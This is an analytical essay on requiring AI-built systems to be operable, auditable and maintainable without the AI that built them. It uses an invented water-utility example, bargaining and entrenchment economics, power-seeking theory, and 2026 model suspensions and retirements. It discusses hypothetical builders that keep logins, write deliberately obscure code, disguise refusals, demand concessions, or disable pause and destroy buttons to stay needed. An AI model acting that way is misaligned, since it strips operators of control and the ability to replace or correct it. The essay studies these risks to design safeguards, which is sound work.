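# Replaceability requirements for AI-built systems handed to human operators

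## What a replaceability requirement asks, and why the builder may be missing

A replaceability requirement is a rule that the people who take over an AI-built system must be able to operate, audit and maintain it without the AI that built it. The rule is meant to address the fact that whoever builds a system for someone else can end up with power over them. Most of its norms are older than AI. Software firms and public buyers have long asked human contractors for documentation, open file formats, tests by outside engineers, a second supplier, audits and staff drills, and most of the evidence on whether these measures work comes from cases with human builders. No single field studies these norms together, and "replaceability requirement" is a convenient name for the set.

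Suppose a town's water utility has an AI write the software that controls its pumps. The software reads the level in each tank, starts and stops the pumps, and raises an alarm when the pressure falls. After some weeks of testing, the AI hands the software to the utility's staff, and the AI's work should then be over. Here the AI is the builder, and the utility is the principal, the organisation that the system serves and that ought to control it. The staff who watch the screens at night are the operators, and the handover is when the utility takes over.

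The utility is invented, but AI systems already write a lot of the software people depend on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure measures how much code Claude wrote. Replaceability depends on how much of that code Anthropic's engineers could maintain without Claude, which the figure doesn't measure.

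### Power during the work and power after it

While it is building, the AI needs the power to log in to the pump controllers, spend money on computing, read the plant's drawings and take up the staff's time with questions. The utility grants this power in exchange for working software. A replaceability requirement restricts only retained power, which is the builder's remaining ability, after handover, to affect outcomes against the principal's wishes. The definition covers ability regardless of intention, so even a well-disposed builder has retained power if its password still works.

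There are at least four channels through which the builder in the example could keep some.

The staff may need the builder's help. If nobody at the utility can work out why a pump keeps tripping, the town's water supply depends on the builder's answer. This dependence can grow after handover even if the builder does nothing. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use "enfeeblement" for the loss of know-how that follows when people delegate more and more important functions to machines. They list it as a speculative hazard for humanity as a whole, but the same loss could plausibly occur at a pump station where nobody has set a valve by hand for five years.

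The builder may also keep access, such as a remote login or an update service that fetches new code from a server the builder controls. Two of the design principles that Hendrycks and Mazeika take from safety engineering apply here. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent has only the permissions its task requires, so it should presumably have none once the task is over. Under separation of duties, no agent can control or misuse the system alone, which is a reason for someone at the utility to hold the master credentials from the first day of the work.

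The builder may also have resources outside the software, such as an account in its name that stores the utility's data, an unspent budget, or copies of itself running on rented machines. Good documentation of the pump program does not address any of these.

Last, the builder keeps what it knows. It may know that the overflow alarm ignores one faulty sensor, or that the night operator approves every prompt without reading it. The utility can get this knowledge from the builder, but it can't easily make the builder forget it.

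| Norm | Channel it mainly targets | In the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Needed help | Staff can look up why a pump starts when it does. The builder still knows everything it knew before |
| Open formats, interfaces and legal rights | Needed help, and some kept resources | The utility can read its own data and may lawfully change the code |
| Tests by outside maintainers | Needed help | An engineer who had no part in the work tries to repair a fault |
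| Second or rotating builders | Needed help, and sole possession of knowledge | Another builder can already take over the pump software |
| Audits | Kept access, kept resources, concealed flaws | Someone searches for logins, outside connections and undocumented behaviour |
| Operator drills | Needed help | Staff run the pumps by hand for a day |

Five of the six norms mainly address the operator's need for the builder's help. Only audits directly address the builder's access, and none of the norms does much about resources the builder has kept. The norms are uneven because replaceability, by definition, requires only that the operator can manage without the builder. A water utility's system could pass every test of replaceability while the builder still held a key to it and could run the pumps without the utility.

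### Operating, auditing and maintaining

Operating the system means running it as it stands, for example by starting and stopping pumps, changing a tank's target level, responding to an alarm, or restoring the program from a backup after a power cut. Auditing means finding out everything the system does. An auditor at the utility should be able to tell why the third pump came on at two in the morning and who can log in. Maintaining means changing the system safely, for instance to repair a fault, close a security hole, or add a well.

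An organization can have one of these abilities without the others. A utility could have excellent operators and nobody who can read the code, and notice no problem until a sensor failed, the manufacturer no longer sold that model, and the code had to be changed to work with a different one. A lack of operating skill shows within hours of the builder's disappearance, but a lack of maintenance skill may take years to show, by which time the people who attended the handover may have left. Audit is the easiest to neglect because the pumps run just as well without it.

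It also matters whether the product needs the AI that built it in order to run. If the AI wrote an ordinary program, the program keeps running when the AI is gone, and the utility loses only help with later changes. If the program sends the tank levels to the AI every hour and waits for instructions, losing the AI stops the pumps, or at best leaves them on their last settings. A requirement that covered only maintenance would not address this dependence.

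### Two strengths of requirement

"Without the builder" can mean that people take over with only the source code, the documents and ordinary engineering tools, or that they also have help from a different AI. For example, if a pump program misbehaves, the utility's engineer either traces the fault herself or gives the code to another company's model and checks its work.

The assisted version is much easier to satisfy, but it leaves the operators dependent on AI in general. An AI can read a lot of unfamiliar code quickly, so the original builder may write a program bigger and stranger than any person could follow in the time available. The unaided version constrains the design from the start, because the program has to stay small and plain enough for the people who will inherit it to understand.

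Either version needs to define what counts as a different AI. A new session with the same model is surely still the builder, since whatever made the model unavailable or unwilling the first time will probably apply again. Another model from the same company is a harder case, and the events of 2026 are relevant to it.

### Builders that go missing for ordinary reasons

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government applied export controls on June 12 to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model that had fewer safeguards and was open only to selected partners. The government was responding to a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order required Anthropic to immediately block foreign nationals, both in the United States and abroad, from using the models.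 Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A water utility with an all-American staff would have lost its builder the same day, for reasons unrelated to water. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1.

Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic had trained to block the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which is the kind of help a utility would need when its pump program went wrong. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the engineer still gets an answer, but from a model that did not write the code. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) describes Anthropic's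 later plan to remove Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions from July 8 and charge for it by use until there was enough capacity to include it again. After complaints, the company moved the date to July 12.

A supplier can also decide to leave a customer. In 2026, SpaceX bought Cursor, a coding tool through which developers use models from several companies. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated August 28, announced that OpenAI intended to stop supplying Cursor on November 12 and would provide no new models before then. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract provided for. Developers who relied on OpenAI's models in Cursor were not involved in the dispute, and the law would have given them little help in Europe. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models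 to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that the EU's cloud switching rules protect customers who leave a provider, but not customers whose provider leaves them.

The cutoff never happened. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended access past the November date and announced a new agreement on December 2, by which time Cursor had become Grok Build. The agreement includes stronger protections over how customers may use the models and their outputs. The episode is evidence that a supplier may threaten to withdraw, but it is not an example of a builder disappearing.

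Retirement is the most routine reason the builder may be missing. OpenAI classes each of its models as active, deprecated (still working, but with an announced shutdown date) or shut down. A model that has been shut down no longer accepts requests through the standard API, the interface other software uses to call it. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) describes the shutdown of one group of models, for which OpenAI gave six months' notice. After the shutdown date, software that calls GPT-5 gets an error message instead of an answer. Versions that customers had fine-tuned (trained further for their own purposes) stop working the same day. This version of GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its time in the API comes to about sixteen months, which is shorter than a pump usually lasts.

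OpenAI gave ordinary reasons for one round of model shutdowns. *Deprecation notice* (2026), a customer email that a user copied into the company's forum, says the aim was to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model. Google planned instead to redirect requests for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones automatically from December 1, 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Software that depends on the old models keeps working, but the answers, speed and cost change. This might be worse than an error for a pump program that gets instructions from a model, because an error at least alerts the operator.

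These cases make a good argument for the assisted requirement, because some other AI was available in each of them. The June order named only Anthropic's two newest models. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that when OpenAI gave notice to Cursor, the tool's chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share at five percent of its customers, and an Anthropic co-founder promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. A customer who could already use several models had little to fear. The cases also suggest that the replacement should come from a different company, since a user who kept Mythos 5 in reserve for Fable 5 would have lost both on the same afternoon. The argument for the unaided requirement is much weaker, because it has to rest on the possibility that every suitable AI is missing or untrustworthy at once, and nothing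 in 2026 came close to testing that.

### Builders that withhold help on purpose

Suppose a regulator changes the rules on water pressure a year after handover, and the utility asks the builder to adapt the software. The builder might agree only if the utility restores the builder's remote login. Or it might demand nothing and supply a change that works but makes the code a little harder for anyone else to follow.

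AI safety theory gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) works from the hypothesis that sufficiently intelligent agents that plan strategically will by default have reasons to gain and keep power, because power is useful for almost any objective. On that view, a builder could find it worthwhile to remain indispensable even if it neither cared about water nor disliked the utility.

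None of the 2026 cases is of this kind. OpenAI's notice to Cursor comes closest because the supplier did intend to withhold something, but the company made that decision, not its models, and it published its reason and the date. There is therefore much better evidence for absent builders than for scheming ones. Someone who finds Carlsmith's hypothesis implausible would still have reason to want documentation and a second supplier, but would probably want nothing more.

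The deliberate case is also harder to guard against. The timing of an export order or a retirement date doesn't depend on the state of the pumps, but a builder that withholds help on purpose can wait for the week when the utility needs it most. While building the system, it can choose an obscure design or leave a gap in the manual so that the utility needs its help more later. It can also disguise a refusal, because an engineer whose debugging request is blocked can't easily tell whether the cause was an overcautious classifier or a deliberate choice by the builder.

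An absent builder exploits none of the four channels, so the utility's only problem is its need for help. The utility can measure that need by switching the builder off for a week and seeing how the staff cope. It would learn almost nothing from the same test about a builder that had kept a login and was willing to leave it unused until the week was over.

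## How dependence on a builder gives it power

If only the builder can repair the pump program when it breaks, the builder can ask for something in return. How much it could get depends on how badly the utility would do without its help. Economists have long studied the same problem with employees and contractors. Their models give a simple estimate of the builder's leverage, which is what it could extract by threatening to withdraw its help.

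### Splitting the gain

Let V be the software's value to the utility over the next year if the builder helps with it. Let F, the fallback value, be its value over the same year if the builder is unavailable or refuses to help. F includes the value of everything the utility could do with its own staff or other outside help, minus the cost of doing it. Suppose V is 100 and F is 40, in invented units.

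If the two sides fail to agree, the utility still has 40 and the builder gets nothing. If they agree, they have 100 between them. The agreement therefore creates V − F, or 60, and this gain is all they have to bargain over. An equal split gives the builder 30. The utility gets the other 30 on top of its fallback of 40, so it ends up with 70. In general:

leverage = (V − F) / 2

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) uses a rule called the Shapley value, which gives the same answer. Each party receives its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join the group. If the builder joins first, it contributes nothing, because it has no pumps to run. If it joins second, it raises the total from 40 to 100, a contribution of 60. The builder therefore receives the average, 30.

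Suppose that a good manual, a practised night shift and an outside engineer who knows the code raise F to 85. The gain from agreement falls to 15 and the builder's leverage to 7.5. The utility's share rises from 70 to 92.5, less whatever the manual and the practice cost, even though the software is no better. The builder is still useful, since V is still 100, but the utility can now refuse it without losing much.

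Two irreplaceable builders are worse for the utility than one. Suppose one AI wrote the pump control and another wrote the alarms, and the utility gets more than its fallback of 40 only if both help. Under the Shapley value, the utility and the two AIs split the gain of 60 equally, so the utility ends up with 60 instead of the 70 it would have with one builder. Dividing the work among several AIs reduces their leverage only if they can do each other's work.

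### Builders that leave, hold out or want something else

Hart and Moore assume that bargaining costs nothing, that all the parties know what is at stake, and that they measure their gains in money. All three assumptions may fail for an AI builder, and their result depends on which ones do.

An equal split is plausible only if both sides can wait equally well. A utility whose tanks will be empty by morning can't wait, and the builder probably can. If the builder could hold out for 90% of the gain, it would get 54 when F is 40. A higher F still helps the utility, whatever the shares, because it shrinks the gain to be divided. F also varies over the year, so a utility that expects a hostile builder should measure it in the worst week.

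If the builder leaves, it has no leverage because there is no bargain, but the utility loses the whole gain of 60. Raising F from 40 to 85 then saves the utility 45, compared with 22.5 when the builder stays and bargains, so the norms are worth twice as much against a builder that is certain to disappear as against one that is certain to bargain. This may be the more useful calculation for most buyers, since the 2026 cases of export controls and retired models involved disappearance.

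A builder might also want something other than payment, such as its remote login back, which the two sides can't easily split. A utility that compares only the outcomes of granting and refusing will grant any demand if it expects to lose less than 60 by doing so, and it may badly underestimate how much it will lose by restoring a login. Restoring the login could increase the builder's leverage next year, which a payment would leave about the same.

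The formula also holds only if the builder can do nothing worse than withhold its help. A builder that still has access may be able to stop the pumps, which could leave the utility with less than F if there is no agreement. If the builder could reduce the software's value to zero, an equal split would give the builder 50. A perfect manual would not change that unless it also helped the staff block the builder's access.

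| Case | F = 40 | F = 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Builder bargains and gets half the gain | 30 | 7.5 |
| Builder bargains and gets 90% of the gain | 54 | 13.5 |
| Builder leaves (the utility's loss) | 60 | 15 |
| Builder demands a concession (the most the utility would give up) | 60 | 15 |
| Builder can stop the pumps and gets half the gain | 50 | 50 |

### Indispensable people and the things they control

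Hart and Moore begin by observing that the utility cannot write a contract requiring the builder to make every future repair at a set price, because nobody can list all the repairs in advance. When an unlisted repair is needed, the parties have to bargain again, and their positions then depend on whether each can do without the other and on who controls the equipment.

Their example is a luxury yacht. A chef can learn a special cuisine at a cost of 100 to himself, and a tycoon who charters the yacht would value it at 240. The skipper is easy to replace. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both his agreement and the tycoon's. Each of the three would get 80, which wouldn't cover the chef's cost, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef needs only the tycoon's agreement. The chef would then get 120, so he learns the cuisine.

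Anyone could do the skipper's job, but he could still claim a third of the value of the chef's new skill because he can keep the others off the boat. Hart and Moore define ownership as this right to exclude other people from using an asset. An AI would be in the same position if any engineer could maintain its code but it still held the only master password to the pump controllers.

The chef's position is closer to what Hart and Moore call indispensable. An agent is indispensable to an asset if, without that agent, the asset doesn't increase the return on anyone else's investment. They prove that an indispensable agent should own the asset. The others can't benefit from it without that agent, so giving ownership to someone else only adds another person who has to agree.

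Applied directly to the water utility, this theorem would imply that an indispensable AI should own the pump software, which is the opposite of what a replaceability requirement is for. This is because Hart and Moore want an arrangement that makes people invest as much as they should, and they don't treat one party's power as a harm in itself. They also take it as given who is indispensable, while a replaceability requirement is meant to change who is indispensable before anyone has to bargain.

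One of their side results does apply. If every agent is indispensable to every asset, ownership makes no difference. A utility might hold full legal title to its software and still be unable to change any of it without the builder. The title lets the utility shut the builder out, but doing so leaves the utility with F.

Leverage has a benefit in these models because it gives the builder a reason to make an effort. The chef learns the cuisine only because he expects a large enough share later, and a human contractor who expected 7.5 instead of 30 might not learn much about the plant. This argument against replaceability seems weaker for an AI, which studies the plant because someone instructs it to. The company that supplies the AI responds to money, but it spreads the cost of training over all its customers, so one utility's refusal to become dependent should have little effect on the company.

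Moore (1991), in *The Firm as a Collection of Assets*, argues that human capital is inalienable, meaning that nobody can buy or sell it, and that people therefore influence each other by controlling physical things. That assumption changes with an AI, whose skill is in a file that someone could copy. A utility that held a copy of its builder, and the computers to run it, would have little to fear from export orders and retirement dates. But the copy wouldn't help if the builder didn't want to cooperate, since the copy would presumably be just as unwilling.

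The models of this school assume that no problems arise once the parties have agreed. But Schmitz, in *Moral Hazard and the Property Rights Approach*, allows for hidden shirking after the agreement and finds that it may overturn some of the school's central conclusions about ownership. This possibility matters for AI builders because a utility that paid for a repair might be unable to tell a good one from one that made the next repair harder. The formula for leverage leaves out this risk because it covers only the price of agreement.

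### Builders that make themselves hard to replace

The builder has a lot of influence over F, which we have so far treated as a fact about the utility. In *Management Entrenchment*, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) study managers who spend their firm's money on things that only they can run well. Their smaller examples include a secretary who keeps the files in a way nobody else can figure out and a plant manager who is always in the middle of a project only he can finish.

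In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a manager's pay rises with the gap between what the firm earns under him and what it would earn under the best available replacement. He has an advantage over the replacement in one line of business, such as railways. At the level of investment that is best for the firm, spending a little more on railways barely changes profits under him, because the extra returns roughly cover the extra cost. The same spending reduces profits under a replacement, who would get less out of it. This widens the gap and raises his pay, so he invests more than the shareholders would want. His own shares in the firm restrain him a little, but Shleifer and Vishny assume that he owns very few.

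The same reasoning applies to a choice of software design. Suppose the builder could write a plain pump program worth 100 with its help and 85 without, or an intricate one worth 95 with its help and 40 without. The plain program is better for the utility with or without the builder's help. But a builder that cared about leverage would choose the intricate one, which gives it leverage of 27.5 instead of 7.5 and leaves the utility with 67.5 instead of 92.5.

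Even a sensible board can let this happen in the model, because it may lack the information to judge an investment when the manager proposes it. Once the money is spent, the incumbent really is the best person for the job. Similarly, a utility might approve an intricate design for its efficiency and find out two years later that only its builder can work on it.

Entrenchment also depends on how hard the investment is to undo. Shleifer and Vishny point out that hiring workers entrenches a manager very little, because a successor can fire them, while building a specialised plant entrenches him more, because it would sell only at a large loss. For software, the comparable loss is the cost of rewriting it. AI has probably made rewriting cheaper, so an obscure program may entrench its builder less than it would have ten years ago. This applies less where engineers have to test every change on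 real pumps.

### An AI without a salary or a career

This may apply to an AI even though it earns nothing, since Shleifer and Vishny don't specify what managers ultimately want. A manager could be after money, fame or a pet project, and being costly to replace helps with all of them. The gains in their model include latitude, the freedom to run things as the manager likes, which an AI could have without being paid.

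In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) studies simplified worlds in which an agent moves between states and a reward function scores the results. He proves that, in a range of these worlds, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation. A utility that can't run its pumps without an AI is unlikely to deactivate it, so making the utility dependent would help the AI carry out such a policy. The theorems describe what is optimal for most possible goals, but they don't establish whether companies train models with goals of this kind.

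Some restraints on human managers don't apply to an AI, however. Shleifer and Vishny note that managers might hold back from entrenching themselves if the labour market reacted badly enough. A later reply, *Managerial Entrenchment, Reputation Building and the Optimality of Short-Term Projects*, adds a concern for reputation to the model and finds that managers choose long-term projects to build a reputation and short-term ones to entrench themselves. An AI has no future employer to impress. Its developer has a reputation to protect but also earns more from customers who can't leave, so it isn't clear whether the developer would discourage entrenchment or encourage it.

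Some economists argue that entrenchment can benefit owners. According to *Executive Compensation and the Optimality of Managerial Entrenchment*, a manager who is hard to remove can trust a promise of later pay, and delayed pay reduces shirking. This benefit disappears if there is no pay to delay.

The best reason for doubt is that the AI that builds the system may not be the one that benefits. A manager who entrenches himself benefits personally, but an AI that writes obscure code gains only if it cares what happens to later sessions of the same model, or to a successor, when the utility asks for help the following year. Someone who thinks AI systems won't care about this should expect little deliberate entrenchment. F could still be low by accident if the AI wrote more code than anyone had time to read.

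### Penalising an AI for gaining power

If an AI might seek power over the people it works for, its designers could try to give it an objective that discourages this. Turner proposes attainable utility preservation, in which the AI is rewarded for its task and penalized whenever it changes its ability to complete a range of auxiliary tasks, which can be random. The hope is that an AI that stays able to pursue many goals will also stay able to pursue the right one after its designers correct a mistake. Turner found that the method produced cautious behaviour in small grid worlds and in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life.

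This penalty probably wouldn't reflect dependence. If the auxiliary tasks are things like filling a certain tank or starting the third pump, the AI could do them equally well with the plain pump program or the intricate one, so it would receive the same penalty for both. The programs differ in what the staff could do without the AI, which the penalty doesn't measure.

The penalty might reflect dependence indirectly. If the auxiliary tasks included getting more computing time, and the AI could foresee that a dependent utility would grant it more, then writing the intricate program would increase the AI's abilities and incur a penalty. But the AI would have to predict a bargain that might be years away. The penalty also applies to losses of ability, so an AI could be penalized for deleting its own login at handover, and it would be safer for the utility to delete it.

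### Measuring the power of the people instead

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) similarly criticizes attainable utility preservation for considering the agent's position without measuring human capability. The paper proposes an AI that tries to increase the power of the people around it, where power means the capability to attain many possible goals. The AI needs a model of how the world works and of how people would act if they had a given goal, but it doesn't need to know which goals they actually have.

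For each possible goal, the AI estimates the chance that the person would attain it, with a discount for delay. It raises each chance to a power greater than one (Heitzig and Potham favour squaring), adds up the results, and takes the logarithm to base 2:

power in bits = log₂ (sum over all goals of chance²)

Suppose an operator could bring about any of 16 pressure settings with certainty. The sum of the squared probabilities is 16, which gives her 4 bits of power. If each attempt worked only half the time, the sum would be 16 × ¼, or 4, and she would have 2 bits. Squaring makes unreliable control count for much less than reliable control. Other formulas combine power across people, times and possible futures, with extra weight on those where power is lowest.

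Because the measure accounts for the AI's behaviour, it includes whatever people can do with the AI's help. An operator who can set any pressure by asking the AI counts as powerful as long as the AI answers. Proposition 10 of the paper covers the consequences for an AI with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable.

Let y be the person's power in bits while the AI is running and x the smaller amount she has without its help. A working pause button gives her one more choice between two options, which is worth one more bit. The AI expects her to press it with probability p at each step, and each pause costs her y − x until it ends. The AI compares the extra bit with the expected loss. With γ for the AI's discount factor, a number slightly below one, Heitzig and Potham find that it leaves the pause button working roughly when

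p × γ × (y − x) < 1.

In the paper's numerical example, y is 100, x is 90 and γ is 0.99, and the AI permits pausing if p is below about 1/11. If people learned to manage better alone and x rose to 98, the AI would permit pausing for p up to about one half. The gap y − x plays the same role as V − F in the leverage formula. A manual that raises the utility's fallback value should also raise x, which would reduce the loss the AI calculates from a pause. But V and F are money values while x and y are logarithms, so numbers from one formula can't be used in the other.

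The exact threshold may be wrong, because the proof raises x and y to a power, while the paper's earlier definitions would make them exponents. With those definitions, and with the parameters for aversion to inequality set to one, the condition becomes p × γ × (2^(y − x) − 1) < 1. The limit on p in the example then falls from about one in eleven to about one in a thousand. Dependence gives the AI a reason to refuse a pause in both versions, but the reason is much stronger in the corrected one.

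The AI usually disables the destroy button, because pressing it would end the AI's help for good. Even if x and y were equal, the approximation in the proof implies that the AI would leave the button enabled only if the chance of someone pressing it were below about 1% per step, because destroying the AI also removes the option of pausing it. Permanent removal is closer to what a utility wants at handover, and raising the fallback value therefore does much less to make this AI accept it.

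These results come from a toy model with one person, two buttons and an AI that knows exactly how its world works. Holding p fixed is particularly artificial. Operators who depend heavily on an AI will be afraid to pause it, so p may fall as the gap grows. The AI could then leave the button working because nobody dares to press it, and the utility would be wrong to take the working button as evidence that it has control.

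*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reports the only experiment, a small one in which a simulated robot was trained in a grid where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five runs the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved aside, without being told where the person wanted to go. The door then stayed unlocked without the robot's help. But the experiment didn't test whether the robot would choose to unlock a door if it could instead hold one open and remain needed.

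### Planning to be absent or harmful

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI might gain more power than the people it helps. For example, some of the research findings it shares with people may be understandable and directly useful only to the AI. They add that it is debatable whether this is a problem if people also become more powerful. It would be a problem for a water utility, because a repair manual that only the builder could follow might raise y but would leave x unchanged.

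As a remedy, Appendix D of the 2026 paper suggests that designers add to the AI's model of the world a small chance, at every step, that the AI stops functioning, temporarily or permanently. This chance would be set above 1 − γ, which is 1% per step in the earlier example. The AI would then have to plan for people who may be without it. Heitzig and Potham expect this to prevent policies that make people depend too much on its presence.

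Suppose one pump program gives the operators 10 bits of power with the AI and 4 without it, and another gives them 9 with it and 8 without. An AI that is certain to be available chooses the first. An AI that averages over the possibilities chooses the second once it puts the chance of its own absence above 20%. Heitzig and Potham's objective gives extra weight to outcomes in which people have little power, and with its aversion parameters set to one, the AI switches when that chance is still below 2%. A small assumed risk of absence could therefore make the AI prefer the program that people can run alone.

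The appendix also describes a harsher version, in which the AI assumes that it may become permanently corrupt. The calculation reverses the sign of human power from the point of corruption onward, as if the AI would then work to minimise it. Elsewhere in the paper, Heitzig and Potham mention a milder form in which the AI starts to act at random. An AI that planned for its own corruption would have a reason to give up its logins and spare accounts, since its corrupted self could misuse them. An AI that planned to be defunct would not have this reason, because it would do nothing with them once defunct.

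Heitzig and Potham don't report a test of either version. Both versions also depend on whether the developer succeeded in giving the AI this objective, which a utility would find hard to verify from the pump program it received.

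## What documentation passes on to people who did not build the system

A water utility can't see what the builder of its pump software wants, but it can refuse to accept the software until it has the documents. How much the documents raise F, the utility's fallback value, depends on what the builder includes and how much of the builder's knowledge can be put in writing.

### The contents of a handover package

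A full package begins with the requirements, which state what the software must achieve. Suppose the pump program never lets the east tank fall below 60%, because the hospital on the hill needs that reserve to keep its pressure. The code contains the limit but doesn't explain the reason for it. An engineer trying to save electricity could lower the limit to 40% and notice nothing wrong until the first day of very heavy demand.

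A description of the architecture shows which parts of the system depend on which, including parts outside the program. A technician about to replace an old office server can learn from it that the alarms pass through that server.

The package should also give the reasons for the builder's decisions. If the program waits 20 seconds before starting a second pump, the delay might protect the pipes from a surge, or it might allow for a slow controller that the utility has since replaced. An engineer who doesn't know the reason must either keep a delay that may no longer be needed or remove it and risk a burst pipe.

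Build instructions explain how to turn the source code into a running program, including the tool versions and the settings for each pump. Recovery instructions explain how to restore the system after a failure. If a flood destroyed its control computer, a utility with the code but neither set of instructions could spend days trying to get the program running on a new one. The utility should keep a paper copy of both, since the flood may also destroy the computer that stores them.

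A list of known faults keeps operators from mistaking them for new problems and reacting badly. If a flow meter always reads zero for ten minutes after a power cut, an operator who knows this won't shut down a working pump.

The last item is a set of tests, with expected results, that the staff can run after every change. If someone adjusts the alarm settings and accidentally silences the low-pressure alarm, a test can catch the mistake before the change reaches the pumps. Outdated tests are also easier to notice than outdated prose, because they usually fail when run.

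### A standard for manufacturers and a standard for inspectors

A technical data package normally includes enough design and manufacturing information to build a component or carry out certain maintenance work, according to DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages arms sales to other governments. The US military has had a standard for these packages since at least December 1989, the date of the version that the Department of Defense's *Technical Data Packages* (1997) replaced. Document Center's *MIL-STD-31000 Technical Data Packages* lists the October 2018 edition, MIL-STD-31000B, as current. The aim, according to EverySpec's *MIL-STD-31000B, Military Standard* (2018), is a clear, complete and accurate description in a form that suits its intended use. One such use is to let another competent firm make the item.

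The package affects the government's bargaining position as the leverage formula predicts. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that the package lets the government invite competing bids when it reorders components. Some defence systems have come with fairly comprehensive packages and others with very little data. Where the manufacturer delivered no data, the government has to rely on that manufacturer for support.

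Under the Department of Defense's *Technical Data Packages* (2009), the buyer chooses the level and elements of a data package according to its need for the data. Whittenburg's *MIL-STD-31000A Overview* (2013) describes conceptual, developmental and production levels, in order of increasing detail, and only the production level fully defines the product. A buyer that orders less detail presumably pays less at first, but it has to guess what a replacement manufacturer would need many years later.

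*Article 11* of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to write technical documentation that lets national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that assess products, judge whether the system complies with the Act. Smaller firms may use a simplified form. The minimum contents, listed in *Annex IV*, include the reasons and assumptions behind the key design choices. The annex doesn't list source code or build and recovery instructions, because an inspector can assess a system without rebuilding it.

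| Item in a handover package | US technical data package, as NIST describes it | Annex IV |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Performance and operational requirements | Intended purpose, and what the system optimises for |
| Architecture | Models and drawings | How the software components fit together |
| Reasons for decisions | Not listed | Rationale, assumptions and trade-offs |
| Build and recovery instructions | Engineering data for making the item; recovery not listed | Not listed |
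| Known faults | Not listed | Limitations and foreseeable unintended outcomes |
| Tests | Quality assurance data | Procedures, logs and signed reports |

A utility that wanted to switch builders would need most of the items in both columns. An engineer with only the Annex IV file would know why the program waits 20 seconds but would not have the program itself.

The EU postponed these duties in 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), they apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include safety components in the water supply. They apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that certain other EU safety laws already cover. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their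 design does not change.

Even then, the Act may not cover the pump program. The definition of an AI system, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IV*, requires the system to infer from its input how to generate its output. A program that follows fixed rules probably doesn't do this, even if an AI wrote every line. If the program instead sends the tank levels to an AI and waits for instructions, the system as a whole probably meets the definition, and the next question is whether it is a safety component. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, which relies on draft guidelines, counts an AI pressure sensor in a water network as high-risk, but the 2026 regulation excludes AI that serves only efficiency, automation or convenience. A utility that wants a handover package should therefore require one in the contract.

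### What programmers know about their program

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) argues that even complete and accurate documentation isn't enough. Naur held that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding of how the program deals with the world, which he called a theory. Someone who has the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify its form, and see how best to fit in a change. To fit in a change well, a programmer has to notice that the new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought that nobody could reduce this kind of resemblance to rules, any more than they could the resemblance between two faces.

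The first example in Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. A second team wanted to adapt the compiler to a slightly larger language and a different machine. It had the annotated code, full documentation, a lot of written discussion of the design, and a contract that entitled it to the original team's advice. In several major cases it still proposed patches that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length, and that would have ruined the compiler's simplicity. The original team spotted these cases instantly and found simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the original team's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

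Naur's other example is closer to a water utility. A producer sold a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production and adapted it to the sensors and displays at each site. The programmers responsible for particular sites had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, but they regularly ran into problems because they hadn't understood the documents well enough. The producer's fault-finders, who had worked on the system full-time for years, could solve these problems easily. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any further document that would have helped.

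These cases apply quite directly to software that a utility receives in full, since the newcomers in both had the documents and the compiler team also had the code. But there are only two, and Invent with Python (2025), a programming site, reasonably calls them anecdotal. The second compiler team also got the compiler it wanted, and its own proposals might well have worked, only less neatly. The compiler case is therefore at least as good evidence that competent newcomers can change a well-documented program, though each change damages it a little. If so, F would be fairly high just after handover and would fall with every repair.

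Naur's best-known conclusion is that recovering a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". He then describes the attempt as costly at best and warns that it may produce a theory different from the original. I take him to mean that it is impossible to recover the same theory. A utility can work with a different one, as long as it is good enough to keep the water running.

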